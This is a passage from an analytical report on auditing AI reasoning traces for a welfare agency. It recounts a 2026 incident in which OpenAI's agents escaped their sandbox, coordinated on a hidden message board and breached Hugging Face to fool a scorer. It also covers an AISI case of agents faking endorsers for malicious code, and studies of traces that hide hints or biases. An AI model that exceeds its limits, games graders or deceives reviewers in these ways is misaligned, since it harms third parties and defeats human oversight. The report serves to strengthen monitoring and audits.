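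Double reading also lets the agency estimate how many bad decisions both officials missed. If each finds 56 and they have 39 in common, the estimated total is 56 × 56 ÷ 39, or about 80. Between them they found 73, so about seven remain. This calculation again assumes that the two officials' errors are independent. With the mix of easy and hard cases above, they would have about 44 in common, and the estimate would fall to 71 even though the true total was still 80. The agency should therefore treat the estimate as a minimum. It could limit the extra work by sending a second reader only a random tenth of flagged records, along with every refusal that leaves someone without income.

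### Planted test cases

Planted cases avoid that problem because the agency knows the right answer. Lim and colleagues' procedure is a useful model. They inserted one error into each of a set of correct traces, checked by hand that it was the only one, and mixed the altered traces with untouched ones. Participants had to identify the faulty step. Without that requirement, an official who called every record faulty would appear to have perfect recall.

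The agency could build fictitious claims in the same way and remove them from the queue before any letter goes out. The planted errors should include contradictions, invented details and omissions, and the agency should report recall for each type, since a good average could hide very poor results on omissions. If an official catches 35 of 50 planted errors, the measured recall is 70 per cent, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 81 per cent. With 140 caught out of 200, the range narrows to 63 to 76 per cent. Testing one person that thoroughly may take months, so the agency might start with results for whole teams. The agency also needs untouched records to measure false alarms. A team that catches 70 per cent of the errors and wrongly flags 2 per cent of sound records has a g-mean² of 0.70 × 0.98, or 0.69.

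The agency can use the same cases to test whether the trace helps officials. Conklin and North plan to compare how often people accept wrong advice and reject right advice with and without seeing the reasoning. The agency could give officials 200 faulty refusals and 200 sound ones, hiding the trace in a random half of each. If officials reversed 70 of the 100 faulty refusals without the trace and only 55 with it, the agency should hide the trace until they have recorded their own decision.

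## Records kept but read late: the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI was storing almost all of the agents' reasoning and actions, but it did not learn of the break-in until nine days after it began. The incident is a large-scale example of what can happen under selective review like the welfare agency's.

OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to break into a program through one specified security flaw. OpenAI switched off the safeguards from its public products to measure the models' full abilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model.

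### Warnings before the break-in

The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August gives the following sequence.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first message for other agents in a shared software store, asking for a missing file | No recorded response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet, partly with the help of such messages | One team observed messages and forbidden internet access at about this time |
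| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the store and probed the internal network | Traced an alert to the evaluation and its message board, but advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Discovered the takeover, rebuilt the store and restarted the tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | No recorded response |
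| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No recorded response |
| 19–20 July | Extended their control over OpenAI's own systems | Responded to a new alert, stopped the tests and connected them with the break-in |

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system. The company had detected and analysed the intrusion largely with AI of its own. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its data. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies could identify the attacker because each had kept its own records, much as the welfare agency could compare its logs with those of the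 ministry that runs the earnings database.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation. That is a fair description of 8 to 19 July, but the monitoring had produced alerts on 27 June and 5 July. OpenAI therefore did better on the first of the four tests of oversight, seeing what matters, than the outcome suggests.

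It did worse on understanding, because the responders on 27 June knew which evaluation was responsible and that the agents were exchanging messages, but apparently did not realise where this could lead. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know in early July that the message board existed, or understand the significance of the communication, although one team had observed such messages in May. A clerk at the welfare agency might likewise notice that the model was carrying notes from one applicant's claim to another's, and never tell the managers who could suspend the model.

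The evidence is mixed on whether staff had the authority to intervene. On 5 July, staff took the compromised store offline and revoked the agents' credentials, so someone had the power to act. But OpenAI now plans to clarify who may pause or end an activity after such an incident, so the on-call staff in June may not have known whether they could make that decision.

OpenAI failed the remaining test, which was to act in time. Activity fell early on 12 July when many of the agents stopped simultaneously, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish, and Hugging Face shut the agents out the next day. Even on 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert at 12:03 and the first steps to stop the runs at 17:37, and the agents gained further control of OpenAI's systems in that time.

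### What the records revealed

OpenAI invited three outside investigators to examine the records, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. Wijk and colleagues received about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' raw reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of those had joined the attack. By matching messages with transcripts, they could follow a discovery from the agent that made it to the agents that used it. They also found that three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

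The agents' reasoning transcripts show that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer, which they believed would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by the wrong route. They had already worked out how to produce the expected answers within hours of finding one another. OpenAI was not using a scorer of that kind, so the agents could have submitted those answers and passed. Someone with only a log of actions would have seen agents downloading private test material and might have concluded that they were after the answers, which is also the aim given in OpenAI's own report.

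To estimate how common this motive was, the investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It found interest in the scorer in 97 of them and interest in solutions or other agents' attempts in 89. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60 and solutions or other attempts for about 30. The investigators did not check these labels closely, and the two motives are hard to separate, but the agents already had the answers, which supports the investigators' reading. The motive matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would not have deterred agents that already had them.

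Agents also wrote openly in their traces, often noting that the attack was outside their task. Some questioned whether it was ethical, but few changed course. The investigators searched all the transcripts for agents that had considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so. They also searched for agents that had disguised their reasoning to deceive the scorer, and found no evidence of this.

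This is somewhat encouraging for anyone who relies on traces. But the agents aimed to deceive an automated scorer and rarely wrote about hiding anything from people. For some reason, they also seemed to assume that the scorer would not look at their reasoning. Their frankness is therefore weak evidence of what a model would write if it expected its reasoning to count against it.

OpenAI searched the reasoning, actions and outputs recorded in millions of past training and evaluation runs to find out where the behaviour had come from. In one training run that contributed to the research model, agents probed forbidden parts of their environment more and more often. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. Training had sometimes rewarded such conduct. One agent,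 asked to recreate software it was not allowed to see, gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward.

The evaluation made matters worse. Of its 898 tasks, there were 198 (22 per cent) that no model had solved, and some of these were probably impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

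OpenAI could hardly have reconstructed this history without stored traces from training. Its causal explanation is only a plausible inference, because a habit can become more common during training for several reasons. A stronger test would be to retrain without the suspect examples and see whether the habit still appeared. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists such experiments among METR's suggestions for the most thorough investigations. The stored training runs also contained signs of trouble before July, but OpenAI acknowledges that hindsight made them easier to find.

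### How much was missing

On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts. OpenAI had selected most of these by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion. When the investigators and OpenAI traced samples of messages back to the agents that wrote them, they found that this selection contained only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler and broader search, which returned all 1,196 ExploitGym transcripts from the relevant week that mentioned the message board. Wijk and colleagues then drew 100 messages at random and traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more to a probable author. From this and other checks, they concluded that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. Because the sample was small, 93 successes are compatible with a true share of 86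 to 97 per cent.

They learned from the broader set, only on the third visit, that some tool records were false. An earlier AI search for deception had missed this. They also learned that a word they had taken for the name of a project stage was an agent's name.

The welfare agency could copy this method. If an official discovers that the model has confused two people with the same name, a search for that exact error may miss related ones. A better search would retrieve every claim for which the database returned more than one person. To check that its archive is complete, the agency could pick 100 refusal letters at random from the mailing system and look for the record behind each.

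Even the final set had gaps. Some transcripts ended too early, and others had lost stretches of activity when an agent's computing environment reset. The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated the times from clues such as clock readings that appeared in an agent's work. In about 139,000 checks against known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. In a benefits case, an error that large could make an applicant's correction seem to arrive after her application was refused.

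The false tool records affected about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The investigators found that all of them were small, obvious tests, as far as they could tell, but could not rule out subtler changes. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two findings conflict unless OpenAI means different logs from the ones it gave the investigators.

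### AI analysts

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the average was two million, one person reading full-time would need about 70 years to read them all. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits, so they delegated most of the reading to AI agents. OpenAI provided free credits for this work, and the investigators used about $400,000 worth, or roughly $300 per transcript.

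The AI analysts made serious mistakes. One left out a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

Other errors were harder to recognise because they were matters of judgement. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The AI analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since other agents had approved the submission. Wijk and colleagues found that the AI analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about.

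The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed. They also could not check its work thoroughly, because it produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow. They believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but they could not have carried out a similar investigation in the time they had without AI.

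Some findings from this process deserve more trust than others. The number of agents that used the message board comes largely from a text search that anyone with the data could repeat. The claim that agents rarely tried to deceive people depends much more on an AI model's judgement, and if that model described deception too mildly, deception would look rarer than it was. The welfare agency could reduce this risk by using another developer's model as its analyst, planting known cases among the records, and requiring the analyst to cite the exact passage behind each finding so that an official can look it up.

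### What the investigators could not ask or publish

OpenAI limited the independent investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and to seven agreed questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The investigation did not cover the events of May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of its response. As a result, no independent investigator assessed the decision of 27 June to let the evaluation continue, even though it fell within the period. That decision is arguably the most important event for judging human oversight, and the public has mainly OpenAI's own account of it.

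OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The private version contained more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted in the report. They also disclose that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

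Forlini points out that OpenAI's report omits the prompt it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues only summarize the prompt, saying that the agents were to use the specified flaw and would fail if they used any other approach. Readers therefore cannot judge whether different instructions might have prevented the attack. An applicant who receives the model's reasoning but not the agency's standing instructions would have the same problem.

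### Records without the model

By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down all work with the research model's family and locked away the weights. It told the investigators that even its own researchers could not use the model. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it prevented the investigators from rerunning it. They could not test whether an agent would still attack without the message board, or count how many agents would obey an explicit warning. GPT-5.6 Sol was available, but it had accounted for only about 5 per cent of the agents involved.

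The Decoder reports that METR, in a proposal published before its investigation began, had asked for outside researchers to be able to run every model involved in such an incident. Researchers would need to run a model to find out whether it would have gone further in other circumstances. The agreed scope excluded that question, and the transcripts alone could not have answered it.

Interpretability methods would have faced the same obstacle, because investigators need the weights to recompute a model's activations from a stored transcript. A developer has the strongest reasons to restrict access to the weights just after a serious incident, when investigators most need them. Text is much easier to preserve and hand over, and OpenAI could give outsiders 1,300 transcripts without giving them access to a dangerous model.

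An organisation that expects to investigate its decisions later should therefore store the raw traces when the decisions are made, and should not count on access to the model's internals afterwards. For evidence from the internals, it could have the developer take measurements while the model runs and add them to the record. The welfare agency could also require the developer to keep an isolated copy of any model under investigation, so that outside experts could test it under supervision.

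### Would the new monitoring have caught it?

Before the incident, OpenAI's monitoring of reasoning traces had concentrated on internal coding agents, not on research runs like these. It has since extended this monitoring to the training and evaluation of its most advanced models, and aims to cover every use in which a model is connected to tools. OpenAI also describes new rules for what follows an alert:

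- The system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces.
- The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and whoever responds may end the experiment.
- If staff cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they should pause the activity.
- OpenAI is building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

OpenAI claims that this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, had it been running. The timeline makes this plausible. The agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, so the page would have had to go out before 04:38 on 10 July. The agents did not share working Hugging Face credentials until five hours after that, but there were already other strong warning signs. They had reached the internet and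 set up the new message board on 8 July, and had taken over part of another organisation's computing environment on 9 July.

The claim is still weaker evidence than a real test would be. OpenAI made it after learning exactly how the attack unfolded and using that knowledge to improve its searches for similar behaviour. OpenAI does not specify which activity would have triggered the page, or how many false alarms the monitor would have raised in the same week. The evaluation involved tens of thousands of agents. At a false positive rate of 0.5 per cent, for example, 30,000 harmless runs would have produced 150 false alarms, and staff would have had to disprove each one within half an hour or pause the work. A fairer test would freeze the monitor's settings, then run it on ordinary records and on incidents its builders had not seen.

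Even a timely page would not have stopped the agents by itself. Two weeks before the break-in, staff had received an alert, correctly identified its source and let the run continue. The new rule makes a pause the default, so it addresses this failure more directly than better detection does. But responders could still disagree about what counts as a false alarm. In a test that asks models to hack, they could easily decide that an agent probing the network was only carrying out its assigned task.

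A pause also achieves little if work resumes before anyone understands the problem. After the alert of 5 July, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. Within hours, the agents were back on the internet. OpenAI now plans to specify who must approve a restart. The welfare agency needs a similar rule. Without one, managers who suspend the model over a mix-up of names could switch it back on just because the original applicant has been paid.

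### AISI's own incident

Less than a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, a similar incident began at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes a cybersecurity test in which the institute ran seven models a total of 122 times. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off their developers' cybersecurity filters. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

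Once AISI had noticed the problem, it acted much faster than OpenAI. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. The team running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines involved. Staff then searched the stored transcripts of all 122 runs, using automated scans and expert reading, and found the other cases.

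The delay had come earlier, when nobody read the records of the agents' actions for up to three days and no monitor watched the evaluation as it ran. Unauthorised actions occurred in about one run in 12, so reading 30 of the 122 transcripts, chosen at random, would have had about a 95 per cent chance of revealing at least one. AISI promised to introduce monitoring that can flag or block such actions as they happen, and began to audit its past evaluations for behaviour it might have missed. In October, it published an update on its security changes and a study of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did.

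In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for the code. The attempt failed because the project required human approval for new code, and the maintainer who read it rejected it.

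## Testing whether a trace reflects how the decision was made

When Wijk and colleagues investigated the Hugging Face attack, they could compare what the agents wrote with what they did next. An official at the welfare agency has less evidence. If a trace gives income above the limit as the reason for a refusal, the official can check the income but cannot tell from the record whether the surname also affected the decision. To find out, someone has to change one detail, run the model again, and see whether the trace accounts for any change in the decision.

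### Adding a hint

Suppose a tester asks a model 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each, then asks them again with a hint that favours one wrong option. The model never chose that option the first time. With the hint, it switches to that option on 40 questions, and 10 of those 40 traces mention the hint. The acknowledgement rate is 10 ÷ 40, or 25 per cent. The tester excludes the other 60 questions because the model did not follow the hint, so there was no reason for the trace to mention it.

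Some of the 40 answers might have switched anyway, since models answer with some randomness. The tester can ask the questions again without the hint and count how many answers move to the same wrong option. If 4 do, the hint probably caused only 36 of the switches:

acknowledgement rate = mentions ÷ (switches with the hint − switches by chance) = 10 ÷ (40 − 4) = 28 per cent

With 20 chance switches, the rate would be 50 per cent, so the correction matters a great deal for an erratic model. The correction assumes that the 10 traces that mention the hint all belong to answers the hint changed. A tester who cannot repeat the questions can estimate the number of chance switches from the answers that switched to an option other than the hinted one. If 8 answers moved to the two remaining options, an average of 4 each, then about 4 probably reached the hinted option by chance as well. Because the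 sample is only 40 switches, an observed rate of 25 per cent is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from 14 to 40 per cent.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They rearranged the options in the example questions so that the correct one was always in the same position. As Barez and colleagues recount, the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 fell by as much as 36 per cent, and the models wrote detailed justifications for their wrong answers without mentioning the pattern. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that this rules out the simple picture in which a question affects the answer only through the written reasoning.

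Those models lacked the training that makes today's models reason at length. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the test to two models that had it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) describes that study's design and results before extending it. The Anthropic study added six kinds of hint to questions from MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the omissions were not simply due to a lack of space. Further training on correct answers raised the rates modestly before they levelled off. In a separate experiment, models rewarded during training for exploiting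 a hint mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

### What newer models acknowledge

Young gave similar hints to 12 models with published weights, in 41,832 runs, and the model switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 of them. The average acknowledgement rate was 69.7 per cent, and individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint 74.8 per cent of the time, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a judge that accepted more kinds of mention. The average also depends on how the traces are classified, and a second method, which began with a keyword search, gave 82.6 per cent for the same traces.

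The kind of hint also made a large difference, and several kinds have counterparts in a benefit file.

| Hint in Young's test | Acknowledged | Possible counterpart at the agency |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | An earlier refusal in the file |
| An expert's opinion | 53.9% | A caseworker's note that the claim looks weak |
| An answer in the question's metadata | 69.9% | A leftover status field in a database reply |
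| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7% | Instructions that reveal which decisions the agency prefers |
| An answer obtained without authorisation | 79.4% | A confidential document attached by mistake |

Models were least likely to mention the hints that an official would find least remarkable. Cornish and Rogers found an even wider split on 445 logic puzzles in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. The model acknowledged a strongly harmful hint in 94.6 per cent of cases but reported fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. An auditor should therefore plant hints that point towards the right decision as well as the wrong one. A model that openly objects to a bad hint may still follow a good one without mentioning it, and nobody can tell from the trace that it did not work out the answer itself.

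A low acknowledgement rate does less harm if hints rarely change the model's answers. To estimate how often a hint changes an answer without being acknowledged, a tester multiplies the share of runs in which the model switches to the hinted answer by the share of those runs whose traces leave out the hint. In Young's tests, Qwen3.5-27B switched in 44.6 per cent of hinted runs and acknowledged the hint in 68.3 per cent of those, so about 14 per cent of its hinted runs were unacknowledged switches. Seed-1.6-Flash had the lowest acknowledgement rate, 39.7 per cent, but switched in only 22.4 per cent of runs, so its share of unacknowledged switches was also about 14 per cent.

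Young searched the traces and the visible answers for keywords linked to each hint, and found them in about 87.5 per cent of traces but only 28.6 per cent of answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) calls this gap thinking-answer divergence. A keyword is only a rough sign that the model acknowledged a hint, since a trace can contain the word "professor" without giving the professor's view as a reason. Still, if the agency keeps only the refusal letter, it will probably lose most of the acknowledgements the model wrote.

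Exam questions with a hint in the prompt differ from a benefit claim, where most information arrives as attachments and database replies. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested a setting closer to this in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They gave 15 models questions with two defensible sides, such as whether a county should resettle Afghan refugees, along with information about the user's leanings. The information appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the leaning. For the answers that matched the user's leaning, the researchers counted how many traces recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

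Every model recorded this less often when the information came through a tool or as raw material. The gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by no more than 7 points. Part of the gap may be coincidence, because some answers to a two-sided question will match the user's leaning by chance, leaving the model with nothing to acknowledge. Gema and colleagues reduced but did not remove this problem by counting only cases in which the model did not commit to an answer without the information. Even so, an auditor who puts the hint in the agency's instructions, where it is easiest to insert, will probably get a flattering result, so it is better to put it in a payslip, a letter or a database reply.

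### Changing one fact in the case

To investigate the agency's main worry, an auditor can prepare two versions of the same claim that differ in one fact and check whether the decision and the stated reason change together. A hint test cannot settle that worry, because benefit files don't contain instructions such as "refuse applicants with this surname".

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (*Biases in the Blind Spot*, 2026) automated this for job applications, loans and university admissions. An AI model read a few applications and suggested facts that might influence the decision. For each fact, their program wrote two versions of many applications, collected the tested model's decisions, and looked at the pairs in which the decision flipped. They reported a hidden bias if the flips leaned reliably in one direction and the tested model cited the fact as a reason in no more than 30 per cent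 of the flipped cases.

All seven models tested had at least one such bias. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than for the same applicants with a majority religion, and cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. An official who read only one of the two traces would have seen an ordinary financial argument.

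The biases involving gender favoured women, and those involving race or ethnicity favoured minorities, which an auditor might not expect. Other biases concerned facts that an auditor might not think to test. Gemma 3 27B approved loans 4.8 points more often when the application suggested good English, and 4.4 points more often when its tone was formal. The welfare agency should test both, since many of its applicants write in a second language.

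To test the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to apply 40 biases secretly and 40 openly. The program detected 34 of the secret biases and correctly flagged none of the open ones. The method's weak point is the quality of the paired versions. A new surname can suggest a different age or social class as well as a different origin. A separate AI check rejected 42 per cent of the proposed facts, mostly because their two versions differed in more than the intended way.

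Suppose the agency's auditor runs 2,000 claims with one kind of surname and again with another. In 1,900 pairs, the decision is the same. In 70 pairs, the model refuses only the version with the second kind of surname, and in 30 it refuses only the version with the first. Pure randomness would produce about 50 of each. McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues used, compares the two numbers:

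(70 − 30)² ÷ (70 + 30) = 1,600 ÷ 100 = 16

A value above 3.84 would arise by chance in less than one test in 20, and a value of 16 or more in less than one in 10,000. The second kind of surname raises the refusal rate by 40 in 2,000, or 2 percentage points. To find a gap of that size by counting past decisions, the agency needed about 6,500 from each group. Testing pairs takes fewer cases because it removes every other difference between applicants. An auditor who tests ten facts should require a higher value, about 7.9, because each additional test is another chance of a false alarm.

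The auditor would then read the 100 flipped pairs and sort the traces by whether the model gives the surname as a reason, mentions it but dismisses it, or never mentions it. Arcuschin and colleagues found that Grok 4.1 Fast often called an applicant's background irrelevant to a loan. Their method counts such a remark as disclosure. If the decision still changes with the surname, dismissing the surname in the trace is arguably worse than omitting it, because it gives an official false assurance.

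*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, describes a related test, which is to change the factor that a trace presented as decisive and check whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. If a model refuses a claim and its trace cites earnings of 1,430 euros, above the limit of 1,200, the auditor lowers the earnings to 1,130 and leaves everything else alone. If the model still refuses, either it had a second sufficient ground or it was not deciding on income. The new trace may reveal the second ground. But if a new objection appears each time the auditor removes the last one, the model probably decided to refuse before it produced the reasons.

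### Cutting, corrupting and resampling the trace

Other tests keep the case the same and alter the trace. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut traces short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased the wording, then had Claude models answer from the altered text. If the answer depends on the trace, removing half the steps or corrupting one should often change the answer. Paraphrasing should leave the answer unchanged unless the model relied on something in the exact wording that a reader would not notice. The traces influenced answers much more on some tasks than on others.

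If a tester edits a trace and the answer stays the same, the result is hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues give the example of a trace that works out the square root of 144. When a tester deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12", the model still answers 12. The model did not need that sentence, but it may have used the same fact internally. Models also often have several routes to a result, so one can take over when a tester blocks another. A changed answer is ambiguous too, because the edited text may be so unlike what the model would write that the model behaves unreliably.

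Easy questions make the problem worse because a capable model can answer them without any reasoning. Its answers will stay the same however much of the trace is removed, so its traces will look unfaithful. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* re-examined Lanham's measure on other models and argued that such scores may partly reflect how good a model is at the task.

Resampling avoids some of the artificiality, because the model writes all the text itself. Suppose the model speculates in the sixth sentence of a trace that the applicant has undeclared income. The auditor keeps the first six sentences and has the model write the rest 50 times, then does the same with only the first five. If the model refuses the application 45 times with the sixth sentence and 20 times without it, the sentence raised the chance of refusal from 40 to 90 per cent. In some of the second 50 runs,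 the model may raise the same suspicion in other words. Unless the auditor excludes those runs, the comparison will understate the suspicion's effect.

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, apply the idea to single tokens. They replace one token, regenerate the rest of the sentence, and measure how far its meaning and the model's later predictions shift. Resampling repeatedly along a whole trace can also show when the model settled on its decision. If the model refuses in nearly every continuation from the second sentence onwards, the following twenty sentences contributed little to the decision. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research that calls such reasoning "performative" because the model keeps writing long after it has settled on its answer.

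However, a sentence can influence a decision without being the full reason for it. The suspicion of undeclared income might raise the refusal rate by 50 points, but the surname might have prompted that suspicion. Resampling from the sixth sentence would never reveal this, whereas changing the surname and rerunning the model from the start might.

The agency can run hint and one-fact tests through an ordinary interface. To cut or resample a trace, it needs the raw text and a way to make the model continue from an edited version. The standard interfaces of the three large American developers provide neither, so the agency would have to use a model with published weights or ask the developer to run the cutting and resampling tests.

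### How good the tests are

In a hint test, the tester knows at least one cause of the decision because they planted it, whereas a tester scoring an ordinary trace has no known cause to check it against. *On Measuring Faithfulness of Natural Language Explanations* argues that existing tests measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how the model works internally.

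Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, checked the scoring methods against known answers. They designed 13 tasks in which the output shows which intermediate computations the model must have done, and used them to label 3,066 traces from ten models as faithful or unfaithful. Most methods did little better than chance and got worse on longer traces. The best method for whole traces scored 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, meaning it would rate a faithful trace above an unfaithful one about seven times in ten. The best score for individual steps was 0.59, and neither method generalized well to other settings.

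*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen et al., 2026) compared eleven methods for judging individual traces and found this harder in subjects that require a lot of knowledge and with more advanced models. A benefit decision involves detailed rules, and the agency would presumably want a capable model, so no vendor's "faithfulness score" is a sound reason to trust one applicant's trace. Results are better founded when they measure, across a group of cases, how often a known influence changes decisions and how often the traces mention it.

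### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought alone does not explain a model's decision. They require an explanation to have sound steps that disclose all the relevant causes, and a conclusion that depends on those steps, so that reversing one would change the answer. The hint tests show that traces can omit relevant causes. Answers that stay the same after steps are deleted suggest that some steps do not affect the conclusion.

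Barez and colleagues also give a reason to expect such failures. A model computes along many parallel paths, while a trace is a single sequence of sentences and can follow at most one of them. Some models answer better when they can first write meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, which suggests that part of the benefit of a trace comes from the extra computation rather than the words. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that much of the evidence on internal paths comes from smaller models. They recommend keeping traces for communication and requiring separate causal evidence before anyone treats them as explanations.

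Zaman and Srivastava regard a trace that omits a hint as incomplete rather than unfaithful. They found that mentions of the hint rose to as much as 90 per cent in some settings when models were allowed to reason at greater length, which weakens any claim that models cannot report such influences. But longer reasoning is not a dependable remedy. In Anthropic's study, the traces that omitted the hint were the longer ones, and Young found no consistent relationship between a model's typical trace length and its acknowledgement rate. The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful matters little to an applicant, who is misinformed either way if the trace omits the fact that decided her claim.

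In METR's reply, which concerns harder tasks, Sydney Von Arx and colleagues (2025) argue that traces can be highly informative despite results like these. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* summarises their reason: reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A hint that names option C requires no working, so a model can follow it and write about something else. If the hint were a coded message that took ten steps to decipher, the model would probably have to write down those steps, and a reader could see that the model was using the hint. Emmons and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish reasoning that rationalises an answer from reasoning that computes it, a distinction Arcuschin and colleagues cite.

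Barez and colleagues' argument is more convincing for a simple, biased decision. A surname can make the agency's model slightly less generous in a borderline case without the model needing to write anything, so METR's condition does not apply. In the loan experiment, the decisions differed, but the stated reasons were respectable financial ones that hardly mentioned religion. A harder claim would not solve the problem. If a household has five members with irregular earnings, the model may have to write out the calculation, but it would not have to write out why it counted an ambiguous bank transfer as income.

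Long agent runs support METR's position. An agent that breaks into another company's systems has to carry results from one step to many later ones, and the investigators of the Hugging Face attack learned more about the agents' motives from the traces than they could have learned from a log of actions.

But a model can make many of the small choices in a long run without writing about them, as Claude Opus 4.7 usually did when it cheated in AISI's tests. Agents also get most of their information through tools, and Gema and colleagues found that models acknowledged information from tools least often. METR's argument therefore applies better to the overall plan of a long run than to each turn the agent takes. The argument also depends on what a model can do without writing, and the mathematics that GPT-6 Astra did without writing out its reasoning suggests that fewer tasks now require a written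 trace.

The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because Barez and colleagues ask whether a trace can justify a decision, while METR asks whether it can reveal what a model is doing. The agency needs both. It can reasonably use traces to find out how the model came to look up the wrong person, which takes several recorded steps, but it should not use them to show that the surname did not affect the decision.

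### An audit for the welfare agency

The auditor should start with fictitious claims modelled on real ones, many of them close to the income limit, where a small influence is most likely to change the outcome. They should go through the same instructions, software and model version as live claims, with the database replies supplied by a copy. The audit would then have four parts:

1. Run each claim at least twice without changes, to learn how often the decision flips by chance.
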